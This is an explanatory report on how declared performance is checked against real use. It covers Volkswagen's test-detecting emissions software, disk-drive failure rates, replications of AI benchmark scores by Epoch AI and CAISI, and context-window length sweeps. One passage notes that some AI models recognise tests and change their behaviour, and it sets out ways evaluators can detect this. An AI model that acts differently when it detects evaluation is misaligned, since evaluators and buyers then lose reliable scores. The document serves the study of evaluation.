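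Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on set routes in varied conditions. They also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for NOx, and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

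Bad readings on the road can have innocent causes, such as steep hills, hard driving or a faulty car. But the BMW had done well in similar conditions. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* notes that two of the three cars, both Volkswagens, were also tested on rollers at a laboratory of California's air regulator. They met the limit there, so a fault was a very unlikely explanation, because it would have had to disappear whenever the cars were on rollers.

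This still didn't prove that Volkswagen had cheated. The company recalled cars in December 2014 and said that new software would fix the problem. Regulators tested the repaired cars, found little improvement, and refused to approve the 2016 models until Volkswagen explained why. In September 2015, the company admitted that its software could recognise an official test.

The software detected tests from signals such as the steering-wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. On rollers, for instance, a car's wheels turn quickly while the steering wheel stays still. When the signals matched a test, the car ran its emission controls fully, and at other times it reduced them.

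High road emissions were common in other diesels. ICCT (2014) collected data from 97 trips by 15 diesel cars and found average NOx emissions about seven times the European limit. A gap that large was a good reason to investigate, but it could not show which cars detected the test and which merely had emission controls that worked poorly outside it. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition cites an estimate that excess NOx from diesel vehicles caused 11,400 deaths in the EU in 2015.

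American and European law had banned such software before Volkswagen sold these cars, but the ban had little effect while official tests took place only in the laboratory. In 2017 the EU began to add a road test with portable equipment. New models could at first emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory NOx limit on the road, and the EU later cut this to 1.43 times. Authorities now also check the CO2 figures of cars already in use. They must report any deviations or "artificial strategies" to the Commission, which takes them into account when calculating the manufacturer's average, according to the European Commission's *Cars and vans*.

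The EU has since written similar bans for other products. Rules that took effect in 2021 for refrigerators, washing machines and some other appliances forbid manufacturers from selling a product that can detect a test and automatically change its performance to get a better result. A 2024 regulation on sustainable products allows the EU to apply the same ban to many more products.

The 2021 rules also prohibit software updates from worsening a declared value, as measured by the original test, unless the user agrees beforehand. A comparable rule for hosted AI models would stop a developer from advertising a score and then quietly replacing the model with a weaker one.

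### Failure rates of disk drives

Makers of disk drives declare a mean time to failure, often 1,000,000 hours or more. That is 114 years, and no maker expects a drive to last that long. The figure describes how often failures occur among many drives during their normal service life. A year has 8,760 hours, so the share that should fail each year is about

8,760 / 1,000,000 = 0.00876, or 0.88%

A data centre with 10,000 drives would expect 88 failures a year.

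*Disk failures in the real world* (Schroeder and Gibson, 2007) compared manufacturers' declared mean times to failure with replacement records for about 100,000 drives, mostly at large computing sites. The declared values were 1,000,000 to 1,500,000 hours, which implied that no more than 0.88% of drives would fail each year. The sites replaced about 3% a year on average. Rates of 2–4% were common, and one system reached 13%.

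A site may replace a drive that hasn't failed, because it is slow or because a cautious test flagged it, and the maker may then find nothing wrong with it. Schroeder and Gibson cite one maker that found no problem in 43% of the drives its customers returned. If the same share applied to all their data, the average failure rate would drop from 3% to 1.7%, still about twice the declared rate. The remaining difference is harder to explain, since the makers' figures come partly from accelerated tests and from experience with earlier products.

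The declared figure is also based on the assumption that the failure rate stays constant for most of a drive's life, but Schroeder and Gibson found that replacement rates rose steadily with age. A buyer who keeps drives for five years therefore needs a separate rate for each year rather than a single average.

More recent drives fail less often, but their declared values have risen too. Backblaze, a cloud-storage company that publishes records of its own drives, reported an annual failure rate of 1.57% for 2024 across about 300,000 drives. Makers now commonly declare 2,500,000 hours for data-centre drives, which is equivalent to an annual failure rate of 0.35%. The comparison is rough because Backblaze also uses older models with lower declared values, and it counts as failures some drives that it removes before they stop working.

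### Three causes and their remedies

These gaps have three main causes, and each needs a different remedy. The test conditions may not represent normal use, the maker may have optimised the product for the test, or the product may detect the test and behave differently. More than one can apply. For plug-in hybrids, regulators made a poor assumption about drivers, which gave manufacturers a reason to design cars that benefited from it.

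Unrepresentative test conditions usually affect every maker's figures to some extent, and the gap between declared and in-service performance changes with the conditions. The EU dealt with this by replacing its driving cycle, which regulators had last amended in the 1990s, but the replacement was not complete until 2020. The new figures were about a fifth higher than the old ones, so the two could not be compared directly. Data centres mostly keep their own failure records and store spare copies of their data. The copies cost money, and by the time a data centre has several years of records on a drive model, it may be too late for them to help anyone choose it.

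While a test stays the same, manufacturers optimise for it and the gap between declared and in-service performance grows. A better test closes the gap only until they learn how to do well on it, which is why on-board meters are useful. Under EU law, the Commission must assess whether it could stop the gap from growing by using the meter data to adjust each manufacturer's CO2 figures from 2030. Manufacturers would then benefit less from improvements that appeared only in the laboratory.

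This monitoring requires a meter in every new car with an engine and reports from dozens of manufacturers and national authorities. Even so, Díaz and colleagues had records for only 13% of the petrol and diesel cars registered in 2023, partly because most manufacturers collect the data when a car comes in for a service. Owners can also refuse to share it.

A product that detects testing suddenly changes its behaviour in response to something that should not matter, such as a steering wheel that stays still. Repeating the same test can't reveal this, because the product recognises the test each time. Testers have to remove the signal, vary the test or inspect the software. Road tests remove many of the signals, but traffic and weather make them less repeatable, which is one reason the EU allowed higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion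 in US criminal and civil penalties over its test-detecting software, on top of larger sums to buy back cars and compensate owners.

An AI evaluator can look for the same patterns. If a model's score drops on longer or messier inputs, the benchmark's conditions probably don't represent real work. If the score drops on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, the developer may have optimised for the published questions, or the model may have memorised them. If the score changes when the evaluator removes only the signs of a test, the model may be recognising tests, as some AI models do.

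Monitoring in use would be harder to copy for AI systems. A meter can measure a car's fuel use whatever the purpose of the trip, but somebody has to judge whether an AI system's answer was right, and often only the developer and the customer can see it. Developers could publish error rates for operating ratings and declared scores, using a sample of real work that customers had agreed to share. Testing before release would still be needed for declared ceilings, because monitoring would come too late.

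## Re-running the developer's benchmark scores

The most direct check on a declared score is to run the same benchmark again. Outsiders who copy the developer's setup closely usually get about the same result. A matching score is only partly reassuring, since California's air regulator also got passing results when it tested two Volkswagen diesels in the lab, though both cars exceeded emissions limits on the road. Most of the errors discussed here make a system look better than it is, but an outsider with a faulty setup can get too low a score and wrongly conclude that the developer exaggerated.

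### The steps of a replication

To replicate a score, an evaluator has to match the developer's model, questions, settings and scoring, then check whether any remaining difference is larger than chance would produce.

The model should be the exact version the developer tested. If it is open-weight, meaning the developer has published its weights, the evaluator can run it on their own computers or pay a hosting company to do so. If it is closed, the evaluator has to send questions to a service run by the developer or a partner, and trust that company to run the version it names.

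Scores reported for the same benchmark may be based on different questions. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix 500 real bugs from Python projects. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI used 477 of them for GPT-5, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch itself uses 484 because the other 16 don't run reliably on its machines. Leaving out those 16 could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, and the difference was 0.1 points for one model that Epoch checked.

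Benchmark settings include the prompt, the harness, the token budget and how randomly the model chooses words. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four software packages that run the same multiple-choice test and finds a different prompt in each. Their default randomness settings range from 0 to 1.

Scoring a multiple-choice test is fairly simple, though the scoring software still has to find the chosen letter in the model's answer. For SWE-bench, the software runs the repaired program through a set of tests. Some other benchmarks use a second AI model to mark the answers, and changing that model can change the score.

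### Epoch AI's check of eight scores

Epoch AI compared published scores for eight leading models with its own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Each model came from a different developer and was released between 2023 and 2025.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Epoch's standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
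| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

The last column is the result of a z-test, which divides the difference between two scores by the standard error, a measure of how much a score varies by chance. For GPT-5:

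z = (85.7 − 84.5) / 2.2 ≈ 0.55

If only chance separated the scores, a gap at least this large would occur about 59% of the time. Epoch's threshold for a significant difference was less than 5%, which requires z to be above 1.96 or below −1.96, and none of the eight differences came close to that.

Developers reported only seven of the published scores themselves. Mistral hadn't published a GPQA score for its model, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed.

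Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare, but its test could have missed moderate overstatement. A gap has to exceed 4.3 points to count as significant when the standard error is 2.2 points, and 6.3 points when it is 3.2. If OpenAI had inflated GPT-5's score by three points, the test would have detected it a little more than a quarter of the time.

Six of the seven self-reported scores are higher than Epoch's, and the seven average 1.1 points higher. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch's, at least six of the seven would fall on the same side one time in eight. This is weak evidence that the self-reported scores are slightly overstated, and the difference is too small to matter to most buyers.

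The test is also less sensitive than it needs to be, because Epoch and OpenAI used the same questions, while Epoch's standard error of 2.2 points seems to measure mainly how the score would change with different ones. For a model that gets about 85% right, a single run through 198 questions has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Epoch says evaluators usually average 8 to 32 runs of this benchmark. Averaging eight would bring the variation between runs on the same questions below one point, so if Epoch followed this practice for GPT-5, most of the 2.2 points must come from the choice of questions.

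Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for the US standards institute NIST, distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Gleb explains in *Why AI benchmarks don't prove real-world reliability* that benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalised accuracy is an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. A replication concerns benchmark accuracy, so it can use a smaller standard error. If developers published their results for each question, an outsider could compare the developer's run with their own question by question and detect much smaller differences.

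Multiple-choice tests also give a developer fewer ways to influence the result than tests in which the model uses tools. When Epoch tried different prompts and levels of randomness on gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, its scores on GPQA, a multiple-choice test, ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain. A re-run that matches the developer's GPQA score is therefore poor evidence that scores on longer, more complicated tasks would also match.

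### DeepSeek's score held up, but its ranking did not

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) began its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, by reproducing DeepSeek's declared score on GPQA Diamond. It ran the model on its own servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. The matching score made it unlikely that an installation fault would lower the model's scores on CAISI's other tests.

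DeepSeek's own results implied that V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's results put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The difference came from the choice of tests.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024, mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
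| SWE-bench Verified, fixing bugs | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, cybersecurity puzzles | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but 14 to 17 points behind on the last three tests, none of which DeepSeek had included in its report. CAISI's results could mean that DeepSeek reported the tests that suited its model, or that it trained the model in ways that helped mainly on well-known tests.

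CAISI's harness may also have been a poor fit for V4. CAISI ran every model in the same simple agent software on PortBench and the cybersecurity puzzles, and reproducing a multiple-choice score is weak evidence that a model works well in that software. A poor fit can't easily explain the 17-point gap on ARC-AGI-2, though, because CAISI's token budgets for agent tests don't include one for ARC-AGI-2, which suggests it wasn't run in that software.

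### How CAISI combined the scores

CAISI used item response theory, a method from human examinations, to turn the results into one level for each model. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In the one-parameter version of the theory, tasks differ only in difficulty, and a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it.

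The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

When two models attempt the same task, dividing one model's odds by the other's removes δ and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂). A given gap in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, easy or hard.

On CAISI's scale, 200 points multiply the odds by 3. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and V4 has 800, so the 460-point gap means a factor of

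3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5

If V4 solves a task half the time, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 will solve it 93% of the time. If V4 solves a task 10% of the time, the prediction for GPT-5.5 is 58%. CAISI gives each level a 95% margin of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the 95% range is about 420 to 500 points for the gap and about 10 to 16 for the factor.

The formula can work well within a single benchmark. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* applies it to 67,000 results from 134 systems. On the one-fifth of results that the lab held back, the formula gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time.

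Giving each model a single ability score works less well across different subjects. V4 equalled GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test but got less than half its score on the cybersecurity puzzles. CAISI gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. More weight on mathematics would have made the estimated lag shorter than eight months. A buyer who wants a model for one kind of work will learn more from the scores for that work.

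### Can anyone check the checker?

CAISI keeps the PortBench questions private, and outsiders can't inspect the ARC-AGI-2 set it used either. This prevents developers from training on them, but it also prevents DeepSeek from checking whether the tasks contain faults or happen to favour American models. CAISI belongs to a government that sees China as a rival in AI, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's chart shows the gap between the United States and China widening, whereas Artificial Analysis's index shows it roughly constant.

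CAISI says it committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. This is a safeguard because an agency that can run 30 tests and publish nine could make almost any model look weak. But unless CAISI publishes the list beforehand, readers have to take its word for this, and committing in advance doesn't prove that the original choice of tests was fair. One of CAISI's charts compares DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks with only those CAISI benchmarks on which V4 lagged, so readers need the full table to see where V4 kept up.

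Other institutions can test the same model with their own private questions. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found V4 level with Claude Opus 4.5 on 70 cybersecurity tasks, which puts V4 about five months behind. V4 did worse in simulated attacks on networks. These results support CAISI's finding that V4 trailed the leading American models, but they don't confirm its eight-month figure, which covers more than cybersecurity.

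Outsiders could also write some of the questions. In July 2026, NIST, CAISI's parent agency, started a programme that tests models on data hidden from developers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that outside researchers can contribute their own datasets. Developers still couldn't inspect the questions, but the agency would no longer choose them all.

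CAISI found a similar pattern in its next published assessment of a Chinese model. Z.ai had declared that its open-weight GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test, and agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding. But GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8, and was significantly behind even the older Opus 4.6. Overall, CAISI put it level with GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

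CAISI had changed its tests, so the fall from eight months to six doesn't show that Chinese models are catching up. It had dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had done badly, and added ExploitBench, a browser-attack test. Readers also can't tell from an advance commitment to one set of tests how the agency chose the next one.

In cybersecurity, CAISI and the UK institute both found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6, although they used different tasks. This agreement makes it less likely that CAISI's cybersecurity results reflect a bias against Chinese models.

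GLM-5.2 also shows how easily a replication can go wrong. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to set out its answer. Scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt, so an evaluator who had left it out might have accused Z.ai of exaggerating its scores.

### Why re-run scores differ

Some re-runs have produced much larger differences than Epoch found on GPQA. They have four main causes, and more than one can apply.

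| Main difference | Case | Higher result | Lower result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, and probably settings | o3 on FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10% |
| Harness | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| Harness | DeepSeek R1-0528 on SWE-bench Verified | 57.6% | 33% |
| Hosting company | GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond | About 80% | Below 40% |
| Choice of tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro overall | Two months behind | Eight months behind |

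#### A different model

In April 2025, Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick by citing its high rank on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the public version ranked much lower. The Tech Portal mentions similar concerns about charts for xAI's Grok 3 model.

The developer's GPQA score for Maverick was close enough to Epoch's to pass the z-test. So a developer's score can match an independent re-run on one benchmark even when its score on another came from a different version of the model.

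The results for OpenAI's o3 are harder to interpret. OpenAI introduced the model in December 2024 and said it could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which other models managed less than 2%. Epoch, which had developed FrontierMath with OpenAI's funding, tested the public version in April 2025 and got about 10%. By then OpenAI had changed the model to make it cheaper and more useful in products. ARC Prize, a non-profit that had tested the earlier version, confirmed that the public one was a different model.

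The test conditions had changed too. OpenAI's research chief had said that the 25% came from settings that used a lot of computation, and Epoch thought that OpenAI might also have used a better harness or a different subset of the problems. Outsiders could not run both versions under the same conditions to separate these effects, because they did not have the December version. The 25% was misleading as a declared score for the product that customers could buy, though it may have been an honest result.

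#### A different harness

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and the score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms the 99.9% but also reports a score of 62.7% for the same model on the same games.

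In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

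OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed these two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company argued that the new settings matched those in its own products.

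That argument is sound for someone who wants to know what OpenAI's customers get. But ARC Prize prefers its standard harness for ranking models from different companies, because every model then works through the same interface. It now publishes both results and labels them.

Readers can still confuse scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake in its launch coverage. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

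OpenAI also seems to have chosen the best of several results. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft sent to journalists gave Astra's score as 98.6%, and that the published announcement gave it as 99.9%. In ARC Prize's results, Astra scored 98.6% with the adapter at its maximum reasoning setting and 99.9% two settings lower, so OpenAI probably replaced one score with the other. This added only 1.3 points, but on a benchmark where results vary more, publishing the best of six settings could raise a score much further.

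Epoch's work on SWE-bench Verified shows that when an outsider's re-run falls short of the developer's score, the outsider's harness can be the cause. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch's tools, whereas DeepSeek had declared 57.6% with a different harness, Agentless. Some models often failed to use Epoch's tools at all, and each failure counted as an unsolved bug. In later comparisons, changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

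In February 2026, Epoch upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits, and the scores of the models it retested rose significantly. Some of its earlier results had therefore understated what those models could do. Anyone who had used those results to show that developers exaggerated would have blamed the developers for a weakness in the test.

Harness differences also affect developers' comparisons with rivals' models. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. The developers copied at least some comparison scores from other reports in 22 of them, and ran all the models in one setup in only eight. Copying is sometimes unavoidable, because a developer may be unable to run a rival's model. But unless the developer says which scores it copied, readers can't tell how much of a lead comes from the model.

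#### A different host

The same open-weight model can score very differently depending on which company hosts it. Epoch sent the GPQA Diamond questions to GLM-4.6, an earlier Z.ai model, through various hosts. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports scores from 15 of them, ranging from about 80% to below 40%.

Many of the failures were operational rather than scientific. Some hosts rejected requests because they had received too many, and others returned empty or unfinished answers. A few had lower output limits than they advertised. One host running an OpenAI model received the wrong reasoning setting, so the model performed the same whether the tester asked for low or high effort.

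For this experiment, Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and then marked them wrong. When it publishes a model's score, it normally keeps retrying until no errors remain. The 40-point spread is therefore larger than careful evaluators would report, but a customer of one of the worst hosts would have experienced those failures.

Hosts had more trouble with the new GLM-4.6 than with established models. Low scores from outsiders in the first days after a release therefore deserve particular caution. An evaluator can avoid most of these faults by running the weights on its own machines, as CAISI did, or by first reproducing a known score through the host it plans to use.

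### What a matching score leaves open

A successful replication makes it unlikely that the developer invented a score or depended on an undisclosed advantage in the setup. It also shows that the evaluator has a working copy of the model, at least for that kind of task. CAISI could interpret V4's weak ARC-AGI-2 result with more confidence because it had reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score.

Repeating a test also repeats its faults. A model that memorised the answers will give the same answers again, and one that cheated may cheat again. If the marking software accepts bad answers, it will accept them in both runs. The software for SWE-bench checks only whether the repaired program passes its tests. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had four maintainers from three of the projects review fixes that had passed, and they would have rejected many of them.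 A buyer that wants code its engineers will accept therefore needs people to review a sample, however many laboratories have reproduced the score.

Reproducing a developer's benchmark score gives little support to a declared capability limit, because an evaluator who copies the developer's setup also copies any weakness in how the developer elicited the model's capabilities. Testing the limit requires different prompts, better tools or more computation than the developer used.

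## Testing stated context windows and knowledge cutoffs

A stated context window guarantees only that the model accepts an input of that length. The model may still fail to find or combine information in the input. To measure how much of the window is useful, an evaluator gives the model the same kind of task at several input lengths and looks for the length at which its score falls below an acceptable level. Errors in this measurement mostly make the model look better than it is.

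A knowledge cutoff is the date up to which a developer says its model has information. Like a stated context window, it is an operating rating, and the stated date can be too early or too late.

In many models, the input and the reply share the same context window. For their long-document benchmark *LongBench Pro*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave most models with a 128,000-token window at most 120,000 tokens of text, to leave room for reasoning and an answer. Models also split text into tokens differently, so a document that fits one model's window may be too long for another model with the same stated window.

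### The length sweep

The usual method for testing a stated context window comes from the benchmark *RULER* (Hsieh et al., 2024). Earlier testers mostly hid one sentence in a long text and asked the model to find it. *RULER* added tasks such as following a chain of references and finding the most frequent words, with each task generated at several lengths. The pass mark was the score of an older model, Llama 2 7B, at 4,000 tokens. All the models tested claimed windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but many fell below the pass mark at that length.

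A length sweep holds the task T fixed, lengthens the input and records the score. The effective context length for a chosen standard s is

L* = the largest tested L for which score(T, L′) ≥ s at every tested length L′ ≤ L

The standard and the task are both part of the result, so a single figure for "effective context" means little without them.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) reports that the open-weight model Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B answered 93.9% of questions correctly with 32,000 tokens of documents, 87.9% with 128,000 and 82.7% with 200,000. Its effective length is therefore 32,000 tokens for a buyer who needs 90% accuracy, 128,000 for one who needs 85%, and at least 200,000 for one who needs 80%. If the score falls in a straight line between tested lengths, it crosses 90% at about 94,000 tokens. But some models' scores drop suddenly, so it is safer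 to report only the lengths tested.

How much input a model can handle depends as much on the task. Another model, Qwen3 Coder 480B, still answered 82% of the questions that needed a single document at 200,000 tokens, the longest input tested. On questions that required it to count, add up or compare facts across documents, its score fell from 93% at 32,000 tokens to 61% at 200,000. At the longest length, it therefore met an 80% standard only on the single-document questions.

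An evaluator can also set the standard relative to the model's own score on short inputs. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents (models that use tools over many steps) on 15 office tasks, such as collecting exam dates from course pages and emails into a spreadsheet. It kept the instructions the same and increased the information in the simulated office. The table shows the results under three standards.

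| Model | Declared window (tokens) | Effective length, 70% standard | Effective length, 50% standard | Effective length, 80% of the model's own score at 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 32,000 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 130,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 16,000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | None | 16,000 | 16,000 |

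The model with by far the largest window has the shortest effective length, or ties for the shortest, under every standard. A fixed standard partly measures general ability, since Gemini 3 Flash got only 64% even at 8,000 tokens. The relative standard removes most of that effect. However, a model that is equally bad at every length would do very well on it, so the fixed standard is better for a buyer who needs a job done.

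These lengths are approximate because each score comes from 75 runs and has a standard error of about five percentage points. GPT-5.2, for example, met the 70% standard at 16,000 tokens with a score of 70.7%. The lengths also count only the information in the office, although an agent's reasoning and tool calls take up space in its context window too. Some of the decline came from agents that stopped searching. Beyond 96,000 tokens, most agents made no more tool calls than they had at shorter lengths, although there was more to read.

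Ranking models on short inputs can mislead a buyer who plans to use long ones. At 8,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 96% and GPT-5.2 scored 72%. At 128,000 tokens, they scored 34% and 39%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### How far scores fall

Roig, who works for the software company Kamiwaza AI, ran the largest of these studies, using 172 billion tokens. He filled a database with invented facts and used templates to generate documents from it. He therefore knew every right answer, no model could have seen the documents in training, and a program could mark the results. He ran each model eight times at each of four randomness settings.

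Roig reports scores at all three lengths for eleven models, and those scores fell by an average of 23.9 percentage points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens. The median drop was 20.8 points, and GLM-4.6, which lost 55.6, raises the average. Two of the eleven are versions of the same model, so the sample is effectively a little smaller than eleven. However, Roig uses the randomness setting that gave each model its best score at each length, so users who don't know that setting would probably get somewhat worse results.

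Some questions were about people or things that did not appear in the documents, so the right response was to say so. GLM-4.6 invented an answer to 7% of these questions at 32,000 tokens and to 72% at 200,000. Invented answers are a particularly bad failure because users can't easily notice them in a text too long to read. A test with questions only about facts in the documents would miss them.

A sweep has to reach the length the buyer will use. GLM-4.7, a later model from the same developer, lost only 3.2 points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the smallest loss of any model whose score fell, but by 200,000 tokens it had lost 29.3 points.

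Chen and colleagues found the same collapse in GLM-4.6 with different material. Their benchmark has 1,500 questions about real documents in English and Chinese, and they validated the answers with human experts. GLM-4.6 has a declared window of 198,000 tokens, but on the 250 longest samples it scored 2.6 out of 100 when they cut the texts to 190,000 tokens and 34.1 when they cut them to 120,000. The score rose even though the cut came out of the middle and must have removed some of the evidence. On shorter samples the two settings gave nearly equal scores.

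This comparison is cleaner than an ordinary sweep because it kept the same questions and changed only the length. If both groups ran the model on the same software, a fault in that software could still explain the collapse. Without such a fault, the agreement between such different tests suggests that the last part of GLM-4.6's window is close to useless and that a buyer would be better off leaving it empty.

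Roig tested only open-weight models, in English, with a method he had developed himself, and nobody has repeated the whole study with another method. Independent evidence supports his result for GLM-4.6 but not the 23.9-point average, which doesn't cover closed models such as Claude or GPT.

### Longer inputs and harder tasks

Scores can also fall because a longer input makes the task itself harder. Counting the companies that meet a condition takes more work with 300 annual reports than with 30, for a person as well as for a model.

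Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CorpusQA*, set questions of this sort about collections of financial, university and property documents. To answer them, the models had to compare figures from across a whole collection. The researchers put the figures into a table and calculated the answers with a program, but gave the models only the original documents. The collections averaged about 92,500 tokens in the set for 128,000-token windows and 905,000 in the set for million-token windows.

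| Model | Accuracy, 128,000-token set | Accuracy, million-token set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.8% | 37.3% |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 71.0% | 11.6% |

All three models accept a million tokens. By a 50% standard, only Gemini 2.5 Pro has an effective length near that on this task, and only barely. Another language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one. This could have introduced some errors, but hardly enough to explain drops of 30 to 60 points.

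Lu and colleagues also gave a human expert 12 questions from each set, with up to 90 minutes for each question. The expert got nine right in the smaller set and six in the larger one, where they ran out of time or gave up on four. That 25-point drop is not much smaller than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 29-point drop. One person and 24 questions are too few for a precise measurement, but the result suggests that a model's handling of long text may not explain its whole decline. This distinction doesn't help a buyer, who needs correct answers regardless of why the model fails.

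An evaluator can separate difficulty from length by holding the length fixed and varying the task. Jain and Velingker (2026) did this in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, using lists of about 26,000 random words, or roughly 128,000 tokens. In the basic task, the model must find five consecutive words in alphabetical order.

| Task, at about 128,000 tokens | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
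|---|---|---|
| Find five consecutive words in order | 97% | 62% |
| Find the longest run of words in order | 23% | 12% |
| Find five, with eight near-misses scattered through the list | 1% | 0% |
| Find five, with the near-misses next to the answer | 98% | 70% |

A near-miss is a run of five words with one pair swapped. Adding eight near-misses barely lengthened the input but cut Opus 4.6's score from near-perfect to near-zero. The score recovered when Jain and Velingker put all eight in one place, probably because the cluster showed where to look. An effective length of 128,000 tokens on the basic task is therefore very weak evidence of how a model will do on a slightly different one.

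The collapse is partly due to the token budget. Jain and Velingker allowed 16,000 tokens of output in these runs, and most failures happened because the model reached that limit. With 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 92% on the basic task instead of 62%. The low scores are lower bounds, and a model that could write and run a short program would probably do far better. But a larger budget doesn't always help. When Jain and Velingker gave Opus 4.6 four times the budget on five of its failures, it either ran out again or declined to answer after using 50,000 to 60,000 tokens.

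Random words are also unusually hard to search. When Jain and Velingker planted near-misses in real documents, Opus 4.6 fell only from 61% to 49%, and GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%. For someone who wants to search contracts or reports, these results are more relevant than the 1%.

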